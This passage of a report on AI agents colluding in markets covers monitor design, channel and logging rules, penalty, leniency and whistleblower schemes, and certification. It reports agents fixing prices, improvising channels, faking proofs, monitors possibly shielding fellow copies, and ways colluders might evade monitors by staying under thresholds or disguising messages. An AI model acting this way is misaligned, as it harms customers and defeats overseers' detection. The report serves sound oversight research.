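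The possibility that a monitor shields other agents matters even if it is unlikely, because an operator could easily overlook it. Checking alarms shows how many are false, but not how much collusion the monitor failed to report. If the monitor shielded other agents, the operator would see few alarms and could conclude that there was little collusion. The operator could test for this by planting some collusive exchanges and counting how many the monitor reports.

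Another precaution is to use a monitor from a different model family than the agents. Copies of one model may miss the same things because they had the same training. If copies can recognise each other's hints, as the agents in Kaushik and colleagues' paper sometimes did, they might also accept each other's excuses too easily.

Two independent monitors could also greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the operator in the earlier example adds a second monitor that also catches 80% with 1% false alarms, and investigates only the exchanges that both flag. If the monitors' mistakes are unrelated, both will flag 64 of the 100 collusive exchanges and only about ten innocent ones, so 86% of the alarms are right. If the second monitor is a copy that makes the same mistakes, the operator runs two monitors and still has 1,079 alarms.

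The evidence that models from different families make different mistakes is weak. Mistral-Small-24B caught 25% of attempts in the committees of Qwen agents at a 1% false-alarm rate, while Qwen3-14B caught 10%. But the Mistral model was also larger, and the two had the same AUROC. The seven judges in the pricing experiments came from several families, and none could tell from the agents' reasoning when pricing had become collusive.

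## How should a channel be built, and who should be able to read it?

Designers have to decide what a channel records, because a monitor can read nothing else, and who may read the record. People who ask for "transparent" channels often don't specify who should be able to read them. A channel can be open to an overseer, to all the agents that use it, or to the public, and these choices can have opposite effects on collusion. If ten suppliers' agents bid for a contract, an auditor who reads the bids makes collusion riskier. Suppliers who read each other's bids can check whether everyone is keeping to an arrangement, which makes collusion easier. Publishing the bids has both effects, because rivals can read whatever the public can.

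### The price of Danish concrete

In the early 1990s, Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete posted list prices but gave many customers large, secret discounts. The Competition Council, Denmark's antitrust authority, thought buyers would get better deals if they knew what others paid. In October 1993, it decided to collect actual invoice prices from 18 plants in three regions and publish them for each plant roughly once a quarter.

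*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that prices went up instead. The average price of the two grades the Council tracked rose by 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by about 2%. The change was clearest around Aarhus, Denmark, where four plants had nearly the whole market. Their prices rose by 20% to 25% between April and July, as the Council's first figures were reaching the industry. Early in 1994, some of the plants' prices were as much as 30% away from the local average. By late 1995, they were all within about 2% to 4% of it, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

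Albaek and colleagues argue that publication helped the firms catch cheats. Before 1994, a plant that offered a secret discount could hope that its rivals would never find out, but once prices were published, they would read about it in an official newsletter. The industry's trade association could hardly have done the same, because a firm with a reason to give secret discounts also has a reason to misreport its prices. The Council took its figures from invoices, so the firms could believe them.

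They also considered whether demand or costs could explain the increase. Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994. But the plants had plenty of spare capacity. Even in 1987, when production was more than 50% higher than in 1994, they used only about 41% of their capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly changed, and cement became cheaper. Prices also rose less in Copenhagen, where the Council had sampled only half of the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much.

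The main weakness is that the Council refused to release its earlier prices, and there was no similar region without published prices for comparison. Some of the increase may have been a recovery from unusually low prices during the recession, but a recovery would not easily explain why the prices converged. The Council stopped publishing in December 1996, after concluding that the gap between list prices and actual prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen.

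### Negotiating through a fare database

The Danish firms only needed to read the Council's figures. According to the US government, American airlines went further and used a shared price database to negotiate. The Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which the airlines owned, collected their fares at least once every working day and sent them to all the airlines and to travel agents' reservation systems. Each entry had a fixed format, with a fare code, an amount, rules and up to two footnotes that could give the date when a fare would go on sale or end.

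According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994), an airline could propose an increase by entering a higher fare with a future sale date. The others accepted by entering the same fare and date, or made a counterproposal. If one airline held out, the airlines postponed the date and kept negotiating. They lost no customers by doing this, because nobody could buy the proposed fares yet.

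They could also threaten each other. In April 1989, Delta offered discounts on all its flights between Dallas and Chicago, while American wanted to limit them to a few. American entered matching discounts between Dallas and Atlanta, where Delta had more to lose, and marked the two sets of fares with the same footnote code. Delta cut back its discounts and American withdrew its own. The price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by up to $138 for many travellers.

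The Department identified more than fifty such agreements. For one of them, an economist estimated that passengers had paid at least $11 million extra in 29 of the 400 markets affected. These are one side's claims, since the airlines settled without a trial or admitting anything.

One traveller, who also owned shares in one of the airlines, objected to the settlement because advance notice of cheaper fares had helped him plan his trips. The Department of Justice replied that airlines could still sell cheap tickets for future travel, as long as customers could buy them immediately. It had also found that the announced dates were wrong 54% of the time. Travel agents received the fares too, but the database was far more useful to the airlines than to customers. The agents' systems did not display the footnote codes and showed only one route at a time, while the airlines had programs that searched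 all the routes for patterns.

The settlement banned future sale dates and footnotes that had no purpose except signalling. It also stopped the company from showing fare changes to airlines before sending them to the reservation systems. Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared parts of the market that the case was likely to affect with parts that it was less likely to affect. Fares fell in response to the investigation but rose again after the settlement, while ticket sales in the affected markets declined. She concludes that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion. The timing suggests that the investigation restrained the airlines more than the new format did. Airlines could still see each other's current fares, which may have been enough for them to collude once the investigation ended.

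### What competition authorities say now

Authorities have since become wary of information that helps rivals predict each other. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission made container shipping companies stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices. South Korea's first enforcement action under rules adopted in 2020 concerned major banks that had exchanged detailed loan data. In *Algorithmic Pricing*, Berger, Kavanagh and colleagues advise companies to consider the source, sensitivity, frequency and granularity of the data they share.

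Those four tests are also useful for channels between agents. A message is riskier if it contains a rival's confidential data rather than public data, next month's price rather than a delivery address, hourly updates rather than annual ones, or one firm's figures rather than an average.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has extended its warnings to agents. Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices* reports that the authority worries that competing firms' agents might interact in ways that weaken competition, and that rivals might exchange sensitive information indirectly through a shared algorithm or data hub. Xinhua's *Singapore watchdog flags AI risks to competition, consumers* (2026) reports that Singapore's authority warned in November 2026 that AI systems could learn to coordinate prices with competitors. Official US guidelines on collaboration between competitors date from 2000, and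 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were revising them.

### Why shared work is different

Openness between agents can do more good when they work together. In Google DeepMind's swarm, honest agents discovered the fake proofs because they could open one another's files. An agent that reads another agent's code may find a bug, which benefits everyone who depends on the program.

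A channel can show agents each other's work while hiding the terms on which they compete. If agents for an architect, a builder and an electrician are planning a school, they need to see each other's drawings, because a cable that runs through a steel beam is a problem for all of them. Agents for two builders competing for the contract have no comparable need to see each other's bids.

Even when agents share work, their peers can't replace an overseer, because other agents in the swarm learned to cheat from the same files. Someone outside the group must be able to remove a bad file before many agents copy it.

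### Who can impose a design?

The choice of design also depends on who can enforce it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three levels of control. Under "singular governance", one organisation governs all the agents and can change any part of the system. Under "federated governance", several organisations place agents in a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and agree on its rules. In "open environments", agents meet over public infrastructure and no central authority governs them all.

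A company whose agents write software can isolate them, restrict their messages or log everything. A marketplace can do the same for the traffic that passes through it, if its members agree, but it can't see what those members do elsewhere. On the open internet, an organisation mostly controls only its own agent. It can limit what the agent may do, or add what Reid and colleagues call an approval checkpoint. For example, a shop might make its agent wait for a person's permission before it writes to a competitor.

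Reid and colleagues leave out failures in which people break the rules they agreed to. Their framework is therefore less useful against price fixing, where the shop's owner might gladly approve the message. In such cases, someone who does not profit from the higher price has to operate the control.

### Closing or narrowing the channel

The most drastic design gives agents no channel and enforces their separation. This obstructs three of the four things colluders need to do: find partners, agree on an arrangement and share private information. They can still do the fourth, detect cheating, if they can see each other's prices. The design also prevents useful contact, such as a warning about a security hole.

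Isolated agents may improvise a channel, as OpenAI's did, or keep prices high without communicating, as pairs of pricing programs did. The operator therefore has to close shared storage as well as message tools. The evidence on whether isolation prevents collusion is mixed. Larger groups of students did stop colluding when they couldn't communicate, and the agents in the 2026 incidents were only partly isolated.

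A less drastic option is to replace free text with fixed formats. Idowu and colleagues suggest limiting messages to information the task requires. This makes it harder for agents to propose an arrangement or explain why they had to cut a price, but it also makes it harder for them to deal with anything the designer did not foresee. For example, if a hotel's agent can send only dates, room types and prices, it can't tell a guest's agent whether a wheelchair fits in the lift.

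Limiting messages to a short list of fields is not enough to prevent collusion, since the airlines negotiated through a fixed format. Designers can leave less room for signals by limiting the choices in each field, such as by offering four delivery weeks instead of any date in the year. They can also make every offer binding, as the airline settlement did by requiring airlines to publish only fares that customers could buy. An airline that wanted to propose an increase then had to charge the higher fare and risk losing passengers until the others followed. A marketplace could require an agent to honour any price it sends. But if Miller is right, such rules may achieve little by themselves when rivals can still watch each other's prices.

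### Controlling who can meet

A marketplace can also limit which agents may contact each other. Ten suppliers' agents can form 45 pairs, but if each may write only to the buyer, there are ten links, none between rivals. This makes it harder for suppliers to find partners and agree on a price, but it also prevents two small suppliers from planning a joint bid for an order that neither could fill alone.

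Rivals that can't message each other can still coordinate through an intermediary. Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* describes Eturas, an online booking platform that capped the discounts of Lithuanian travel agencies. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held that agencies could be liable if they knew about the cap and accepted it, even without a formal agreement among them. An operator that bans messages between rivals should therefore also check what its own system sends them.

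Idowu and colleagues also suggest shuffling agents between groups so that they don't form stable partnerships. New partners did disrupt Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pricing programs, but shuffling would probably do less to stop language models that have a channel from colluding.

Another design verifies identities. Chan and colleagues divide this into confirming who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Verification would stop one company from posing as three independent bidders and make it harder for a banned agent to return under a new name. Idowu and colleagues warn that developers can copy or slightly modify an agent almost for free, so verification has to identify the company behind the agent.

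But if rivals can also see the identities, colluders will find it easier to recognise partners and to punish whichever one breaks their agreement. Chan and colleagues point out that an identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when necessary, such as for a court case. The overseer would then know who everyone is, while rivals would see only names that change with each tender. The drawback is that a reliable agent can't build a reputation among its peers. Agents may also work out who is behind a name, especially in a small market where only one supplier sells a particular product. The case for this design is theoretical, because no experiment described here has compared agents with visible and hidden identities.

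Restricting search in a directory also makes it harder to find partners for collusion. A buyer could search for every supplier of steel beams, while a supplier could search for customers but not for the other companies in the same tender. The restriction should never hide new suppliers from buyers, because new competitors can break up a cartel, as Free Mobile did in France. Honest suppliers would lose a convenient way to find subcontractors, and agents might respond by keeping their own lists or using another directory. There is little evidence on this approach either.

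### Delaying the news

An operator can make it harder for colluding sellers to catch a cheat by releasing price information late or only as an average. If ten sellers charge the same price and one cuts its price by 10%, the average falls by only 1%, which could have many causes. Averages don't help when there are only two sellers, because each can work out the other's price from the average and its own.

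Delaying the release of information is a weaker safeguard against collusion than it looks. In the repeated-game model, ten equal sellers can sustain collusion if δ^k ≥ 0.9, where δ is how much they value next period's profit relative to this period's and k is the number of periods before the others notice a cheat. If they set prices monthly and δ is 0.99, collusion holds as long as the others notice within ten months, since 0.99^10 is about 0.904, and fails at eleven. A three-month delay would not stop firms this patient from colluding. The Danish figures typically came out three months late, and prices still rose.

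Delayed or averaged figures are also less useful to honest agents. Buyers can't compare recent prices, and suppliers may respond too slowly to a shortage. Safety warnings should therefore go out immediately and in full. Colluders who have another channel can get around the delay by reporting their sales to each other, as the firms do in Awaya and Krishna's model.

The case of the concrete market is evidence that publishing detailed prices can raise them. Albaek and colleagues also cite studies of American railways, where freight rates rose after Congress required disclosure of contract terms. Neither case shows whether publishing only average prices, or publishing prices after a longer delay, would have kept prices down.

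### Keeping and reading full logs

The last design leaves the channel open, records everything and has an independent monitor read it. This makes all four jobs riskier but doesn't directly prevent any of them. It also preserves nearly all useful cooperation, but it takes staff time and reduces privacy.

Idowu and colleagues recommend logging the messages themselves, when and by what route each was sent, what the agents did afterwards, and what they read from or wrote to shared memory. A log of direct messages alone would not have shown how the cheating first spread in DeepMind's swarm. They also recommend auditing at random as well as after an alarm, so that agents can't predict when someone will look closely.

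The monitor's independence matters because the people who run a system may not want to find problems. Idowu and colleagues say that the team responsible for the agents' performance should not set the thresholds for detecting collusion. They compare the monitor with the "probity advisors" who attend meetings about construction contracts solely to watch for side deals.

Agents could respond to monitoring by disguising their messages or moving to another channel. Since monitors miss many careful colluders, it makes sense to combine logging with limits on what agents can send and to whom.

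### Who keeps the logs when the principals are rivals?

A company can keep the logs of a channel that only its own agents use. Choosing who keeps them is harder in a marketplace, because the logs may contain each supplier's costs, spare capacity and lowest acceptable price, and every possible keeper has a reason to misuse them or would have difficulty using them well.

If each supplier keeps its own logs, its secrets are safe, but a supplier that colludes can delete the evidence. If the buyer keeps them, it can read how low each supplier was prepared to go and demand that price next time, which would give suppliers a good reason to avoid the channel. If the marketplace keeps them, it could sell pricing advice based on everyone's data. The American lawsuits against RealPage concern software that recommended prices using competitors' non-public information. A log kept to prevent collusion could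 become the kind of data hub that the British authority warns about.

An outside monitor that sells nothing to either side seems the best keeper of the logs, but its access should be limited. Software could read the messages on a machine that releases only alarms, and a person would open the messages that triggered an alarm or were selected for a random audit. Suppliers should never see each other's logs, even during an investigation, and the monitor should delete old records after a fixed period. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) summarises an American antitrust official's 2026 advice to companies as knowing what data go into pricing tools and where the outputs go. The same rule would be sensible for a monitor.

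An agent's private instructions and reasoning need more protection than its messages because they may state the supplier's lowest price directly. But some of the better tests for collusion require them. As a compromise, each supplier could store this material and give the monitor a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. After an alarm, the monitor could demand the file and use the fingerprint to check that it was the original. This protects trade secrets when there has been no alarm, but the monitor loses the chance to spot a plan in the agents' reasoning before they carry it out.

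### Ten suppliers and one buyer

A simple tender shows how these choices fit together. Suppose a group of hospitals buys 100,000 boxes of gloves a month from one of ten suppliers, each represented by an agent. A box costs a supplier 4 euros, and the hospitals will pay at most 5. If the suppliers compete, the price should end up close to 4. If all ten collude, they can charge 5 and take turns winning, which costs the hospitals up to 100,000 euros a month extra.

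Hiding the results would do little to break up this cartel, because a supplier that loses when it was its turn to win knows immediately that someone has cheated. The hospitals could make suppliers less certain of this by scoring quality and delivery as well as price, so that a loss might have an innocent cause, but that would give hospital staff more room for favouritism. The design should therefore focus on preventing an agreement.

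Before the tender, an independent monitor verifies each supplier and checks who owns it, so that no company can bid twice. The suppliers receive temporary names and don't learn who else is bidding or how many bidders there are. They also declare who provided their agent and whether that provider works for a competitor, because two suppliers that use the same pricing service could otherwise coordinate through it without exchanging a message.

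During the tender, an agent can write only to the hospitals' system. Its bid has fields for the price, the delivery week and the safety certificates, and the price is binding. If the agent has a question that does not fit the form, such as whether the hospitals accept gloves with a longer cuff, it sends the question as free text. A member of staff rewrites the question and answers it for all bidders at the same time, without saying who asked. Rewriting takes a few minutes and leaves a supplier little control over what its rivals read.

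Safety warnings and joint bids are useful forms of cooperation that need their own procedures. An agent that discovers a contaminated batch reports it to a safety officer, who warns everyone the same day. Two small suppliers that want to bid together can ask the monitor to open a logged channel for that tender, but they may not then submit separate bids.

All bids are sealed, and nobody can change a bid after seeing another. After the award, each loser learns only that it lost, and the hospitals publish an average price once a year. A public hospital might have to disclose more. Idowu and colleagues note that transparency helps fight corruption even though it can make collusion easier, so the auditor should see every bid even if the suppliers do not.

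Monitoring takes little work on this scale. If each of the ten agents sends 20 messages a month, they send 2,400 a year. A monitor that flags 1% of innocent messages would raise about 24 false alarms a year, and checking each one for ten minutes would take four hours in total. One person could even read every message. The monitor would also compare the bids with the cost of making gloves, since ten bids near 5 euros would be suspicious even if the messages looked innocent.

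The suppliers' owners could still meet for dinner and agree on a price, and no channel design can prevent that. This one would mainly stop their agents from reaching an agreement through the tender itself. It combines six of the seven designs, with isolation applying only between the suppliers:

| Design | Job it obstructs | Useful cooperation it costs | How agents might respond | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
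| No channel, enforced isolation | Finding partners, agreeing, sharing private information | Nearly all of it | Improvise a channel or coordinate silently | Mixed; complete isolation largely untested |
| Fixed formats | Agreeing, sharing private information | Unforeseen questions | Signal through the fields | Airlines negotiated through one; fares rose again after limits |
| Limits on contact | Finding partners, agreeing | Joint bids, direct warnings | Coordinate through a shared platform or supplier | Eturas shows the gap; re-pairing lowered programs' prices |
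| Identities known only to the overseer | Finding partners, punishing the right cheat | Reputation among peers | Recognise each other by products or habits | Mostly theory |
| Restricted directory search | Finding partners | Finding subcontractors | Keep lists or use another directory | Very little |
| Delayed or averaged broadcasts | Catching cheats | Quick responses to the market | Exchange their own figures | Detailed publication preceded higher prices in Denmark |
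| Full logs and an independent monitor | None directly; all become riskier | Little, apart from privacy | Disguise messages or move elsewhere | Good for open plotting, weak for careful colluders |

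## Which rules around a channel reduce collusion?

A channel's log is only useful if there are rules for responding to collusion and someone with the power to apply them. Suppose the monitor of the glove tender finds a message in which two suppliers' agents agree to bid 5 euros. The hospitals save nothing unless someone can reject the bids, fine the suppliers or exclude them from the next tender. In DeepMind's swarm, whistleblowers had good evidence of cheating, but nobody who could act on it was reading their reports.

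### A written ban and enforced penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with a system of penalties. It used a Cournot market, a model in which sellers choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. Two firms, each run by a language model, could make the same two products. They couldn't exchange messages, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits, and kept notes from round to round.

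Firms in such a market can collude by each leaving one product to the other. The study builds on earlier work by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of a product is 100 dollars minus half its total quantity, and each firm can make one product for 40 dollars a unit and the other for 50. If the firms compete, both products sell for about 63 dollars and each firm earns about 1,444 dollars a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, and 60 units of it, the price rises to 70 dollars and each firm earns 1,800.

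Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran this market without rules, with a written ban, and with enforced penalties. The ban was a notice in each firm's prompt. It prohibited coordination, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firm's decisions. In the enforced version, a program checked the public market data every round. A firm that looked suspicious received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, and could be suspended for several rounds. It could return to good standing by spreading its production more evenly. The program could impose only penalties listed in a public rulebook, and each firm could see its own status and its rival's.

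| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion (3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion (4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Each column covers 90 runs across six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The penalties lowered the average score in all six pairings. The ban made little difference overall, and its effect varied by model. It lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok, but the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

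An instruction to avoid collusion eliminated GPT-5.4's excess profits in the pricing experiments described earlier, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' conclusion that prohibitions "do not bind under optimisation pressure" is too general. In the pricing experiments, the instruction was part of the goal set by the agent's own user. In the Cournot market, the ban looked like a regulator's notice, and the firm's goal was still to maximise profit. A ban may therefore work with some models if the principal wants the agent to obey it, but that doesn't help when the principal profits from collusion.

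### Did customers gain anything?

The reduction in collusion is harder to interpret than it looks in the table, because the enforcing program monitored the same things that determined the score. The score depends on how much each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, relative to the competitive outcome. The program penalised firms for both and sent them notices advising them to diversify, in effect telling them how to get a better score.

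Specialisation isn't always bad for customers. In Lin and colleagues' study, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If two firms specialise in opposite products this way, they supply 85 units of each in total, and the price is $57.50, which is lower than under competition. Each firm also earns slightly less than it would by competing, but the outcome would still count as severe collusion on the scale.

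Total profits fell by 16% with enforcement, which suggests that the firms colluded less, but some of that drop came from the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no average prices. Their experiment is good evidence that language models respond to penalties, but weaker evidence that customers benefited. It also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice in the notices.

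The result may not carry over to agents that can talk. For example, two firms with a private channel could discuss how to stay just below the program's thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say future tests should include communication and more than two firms. They also chose the penalty sizes through trials in the same market, so those settings might work less well elsewhere.

### How large does a penalty have to be?

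Penalties deter a profit-seeking firm if

pS ≥ Δπ,

where Δπ is the extra profit from collusion, p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, and S is the size of the penalty. In the example above, dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 dollars a round. The lowest fine takes 35% of 1,800, or 630 dollars, so it deters the firm if the chance of paying it is at least 57%. A fine of 75% needs a chance of only 26%.

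A system that starts with a warning deters somewhat less, because a warning costs the firm nothing, but it also does less harm when the alarm is false. Most alarms may be false when collusion is rare. The threat of penalties alone was not enough in the Cournot market, where the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. It imposed only 12 suspensions and rejected 244 others because the suspicious pattern hadn't lasted long enough.

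*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports another experiment, in which small fines had little effect. A language model acting as a "Warden" could fine agents that were setting prices. With two agents, profits fell from 44% to 39% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels, a change well within the margin of error. With three agents, the figure rose from 15% to 31%. The researchers had told the Warden to fine the firms as little as possible, and it took only about 4% of the two agents' profits. Nearly a fifth of those profits came from collusion, so colluding was still profitable after the fines.

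A penalty can also hurt customers. If the program suspends one of two Cournot firms, the other becomes the only seller of both products. With Lin and colleagues' figures, the remaining firm would earn up to $3,025 a round, more than twice what it earns under competition. Customers would pay $72.50 for one product and $77.50 for the other, even more than when the firms divide the market. Fines are a better choice than suspensions where there are few sellers.

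### Whom does the penalty hurt?

Idowu and colleagues suggest penalties that do not involve money, such as taking away an agent's tools or communication channels. A platform could also limit an offender to low-value deals, exclude it for a while, or ban it permanently. People already use some of these penalties on each other. The World Bank, for example, barred a construction company from its projects for four and a half years over collusion and corruption in the Philippines.

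Such penalties deter an agent only if they affect something it is trying to achieve. If a program is still learning, the designer can subtract the penalty from its reward. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues, who subtracted a penalty whenever a pricing program charged more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. A language model that doesn't learn between tasks can respond to a penalty only if its prompt or notes mention it. Even then, a ban that starts after its task ends has no effect on that task.

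The ban would still hurt the person or company behind the agent, unless they can replace it with a cheap copy that has a clean record. Penalties should therefore apply to them directly, for example through a deposit they lose if their agent colludes.

### The race to confess

A leniency programme is meant to break up a cartel by letting the first member that confesses escape punishment. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. It would otherwise have paid about 1.2 billion euros. Other members that cooperated received smaller reductions.

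Idowu and colleagues propose the same offer for AI agents. Suppose two shops' agents have agreed on a high price, which will earn each shop another 100 euros. If someone exposes the agreement, each shop pays a fine of 300, except that the first to report pays nothing. If neither agent reports, there is a 10% chance that a monitor discovers the agreement. If both report, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows what one shop can expect to gain or lose:

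| | The other agent stays silent | The other agent reports |
|---|---|---|
| This agent stays silent | +70 | −300 |
| This agent reports | 0 | −150 |

An agent that trusts its partner should stay silent, because it then gains 70 instead of 0. An agent that expects its partner to report should report too, because it then loses 150 on average instead of 300. In this example, reporting is the better choice if the agent thinks its partner is more than 32% likely to report.

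Leniency therefore works better with a good monitor. If the chance of discovery rises from 10% to 40%, each shop can expect to lose 20 euros when both agents stay silent, so reporting is better whatever the other agent does. A reward of more than 70 euros for the first report would have the same effect. A private channel could weaken leniency, because the agents could use it to reassure each other that neither will report.

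AI agents may also differ from the executives these programmes were designed for. The shop would pay the 300 euros, so the fine matters to the agent only if its goal includes the shop's profits. Even then, its owner might have told it never to confess. Two copies of the same model might also expect each other to make the same choice. They would then stay silent, because joint silence earns 70 euros and joint confession loses 150.

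A pricing program that learned to keep prices high may have nothing to confess, because it may have no internal state that corresponds to knowing about an agreement, as Idowu and colleagues point out. They describe a proposal by Banerjee that would not need a confession. A platform promises to compensate the first seller that cuts its price for revenue lost if the others retaliate with their own cuts. If the guarantee removes the fear of retaliation, every seller wants to cut first, and in theory the platform never has to pay. In practice, sellers might stage a price war to collect the money.

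### Rewards for whistleblowers

A platform could also reward agents outside the cartel for reporting it. Idowu and colleagues suggest paying other traders for reports that prove correct, or using observer agents that don't trade. Neither has a share of the cartel's profits to lose, so a smaller reward may be enough. But if the reward is too large, traders might neglect their work to look for suspects, and colluders might take turns reporting each other.

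In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a system that rewards agents for reporting collusion among robots and other machines that work together. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins. If it colludes and another agent reports it, the system can use the deposit to reward the reporter. The reporter also puts down a deposit, which it loses if the report turns out to be false. Liu and colleagues report that in simulations and tests with physical machines, the rewards led colluders to defect, and performance was close to that of a group without collusion.

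The reporter's deposit discourages false accusations only if the platform is good at checking reports. Suppose a successful report earns 100 euros and the deposit is 25. A false report is profitable if it has more than a 20% chance of being accepted. Raising the deposit to 100 increases the required chance to 50%, but it also discourages honest reporters. If the platform confirms only 40% of true reports, an honest reporter gains 25 euros on average with the smaller deposit and loses 20 with the larger one.

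Liu and colleagues present their system as an alternative to detecting collusion, but someone still has to decide whether each report is true. That should be fairly easy if the reporter can point to a message in a shared log, but it is much harder if the agents coordinated silently or the only evidence is an agent's summary of what happened.

Liu and colleagues expect colluders to demand collateral from each member, which a member would lose by reporting. Colluders might also try to identify the reporter and retaliate. The system protects reporters with ring signatures, a cryptographic method that shows a message came from a member of a group without revealing which one. This offers little protection in a cartel of two, because the agent that didn't report knows who did. A public list of penalties could also reveal the reporter as the only member not punished.

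When agents work on one task for the same company, they may need a way to file complaints more than they need a reward. The person who reads the complaints should be able to pause the work and tell the agents what came of them. A visible response seems to help, since fewer of Vaid's agents copied a cheat when the record showed that an audit had reversed the decision to accept it, though most still did.

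### Keeping the enforcer in check

An agent that can punish others also gains influence over them. If one supplier's agent could get another suspended, it could threaten to do so unless the other raised its prices. The threat could work even if the accusation was false, because a suspension might make the other supplier lose an important contract before anyone checked the evidence.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues limit this danger by fixing the rules before the market opens and recording every penalty in a log that nobody can alter. An enforcer can't invent a punishment, and an outsider can check whether the enforcer followed the rules. But colluders can also learn from published thresholds what to avoid. One compromise would be to publish the penalties and the grounds for appeal but keep some of the tests secret.

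Fixed rules can still produce odd results. In one run, a firm faced a penalty rate of 100% while its only rival was in good standing, even though it takes two firms to divide a market. The rival may have regained its standing by changing its behaviour, but the penalised firm should be able to ask for an explanation. A person should review any penalty that could put a seller out of business.

Idowu and colleagues also recommend rotating the overseers. Human regulators who work with the same companies for years can come to share those companies' view of the industry, and agents could learn what a monitor fails to detect if it never changes.

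### Preventing collusion before it starts

Some rules don't depend on detecting collusion. Idowu and colleagues recommend testing a group of agents in a simulation, then in a small pilot, before giving it important work. They also describe certificates in which bidders declare that they haven't consulted their competitors. A principal could sign one for its agent, which wouldn't stop the agent from talking to rivals but would make the principal easier to prosecute if it had lied.

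Another proposal is to mix models from different developers, since copies of one model may settle on the same strategy. Idowu and colleagues cite a finding by Keppo and colleagues that language models colluded less when the agents were more numerous and more varied. In the Cournot market, however, mixed pairs colluded at least as much as identical ones. When there were no rules, mixed pairs had an average score of 3.22 and identical pairs 2.98. Variety may matter less when there are only two sellers, so relying on it would be risky.

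### Who can impose these rules?

A company can retrain its agents or shut them down, and it has good reason to if they get around its rules, for example by approving each other's bad code. It has much less reason to intervene if they fix prices with a competitor's agents, because it shares the profits.

A marketplace can require deposits, verify sellers and suspend offenders, but it may have a conflict of interest. In the glove tender, the hospitals buy 100,000 boxes a month whether the price is 4 or 5 euros. A marketplace that takes 5% of sales would earn 20,000 euros a month if the suppliers compete and 25,000 if they collude. Charging a fixed fee and letting an outside body decide on penalties would be safer. Sellers might still move to a marketplace with weaker rules, and Idowu and colleagues worry that competition between marketplaces could lower standards everywhere.

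Nobody can suspend an agent from an open network that has no owner. Agents can refuse to deal with known offenders, but only if offenders can't easily change their names. Software can hold deposits and pay rewards automatically, as in Liu and colleagues' system, but that system also assumes an honest manager. On an open network, the agents' principals would first have to agree on who that manager should be.

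Governments can act in all three settings, because they can punish the people and companies behind the agents. In an Australian case that Idowu and colleagues describe, two waste companies had agreed to raise their prices. A court fined them A$30 million and A$3.5 million, and banned their former chief executives from managing corporations for five years. The threat of such a ban gives executives a personal reason to find out what their agents are doing.

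### What competition law covers

According to the certification paper, prosecutors could readily act under existing US law if two companies' chatbots agreed by email to raise prices, because the messages would be evidence of a conspiracy. But tacit collusion, in which agents coordinate silently, is largely legal in the major economies, even though it can do as much harm. A channel's log could therefore give prosecutors evidence they lack when agents coordinate silently.

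It is less clear who would be liable. Idowu and colleagues list three candidates: the model's developer, the company that adapted and deployed the agent, and the platform's operator. The agent itself is not a legal person. In the Eturas case, the EU's Court of Justice made the travel agencies' liability depend partly on whether they knew about the cap on discounts. If courts applied the same test to agents' messages, companies would have a reason not to read them. Lawmakers could remove that reason by holding companies responsible for whatever their agents agree to.

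Recent cases have focused on software that connects competitors. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage over its pricing software under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. The most recent law the certification paper cites, California's Assembly Bill 325 from 2025, protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. That should make it easier to bring a case, but the researchers consider it only a first step because current law still relies on clear signs of intent to collude.

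### Should agents need a certificate?

To close that gap, the researchers propose that reasoning agents pass a test before they make market decisions. Regulators would assume an agent colludes until its user shows otherwise. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers couldn't train agents to pass them. An agent would have to set sensible prices near the competitive level against copies of itself, agents known to collude and agents known to compete. The certificate for passing would cover a fixed prompt template, and further training or extra instructions would void it.

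Critics could object that a simulated market is too simple to predict what happens in a real one. The researchers reply that real markets often have stable competitors and predictable demand, which make collusion easier, and that nobody can measure excess profits directly in a real market because nobody knows exactly how customers would respond to other prices. This measurement problem is a good reason to use simulations, but it doesn't show that a particular simulation is realistic. In the researchers' experiments, adding a third seller reduced collusion when the prompt only told agents to maximise profit, but not when it hinted at cooperation or ordered collusion, so having more sellers doesn't always make a certificate unnecessary.

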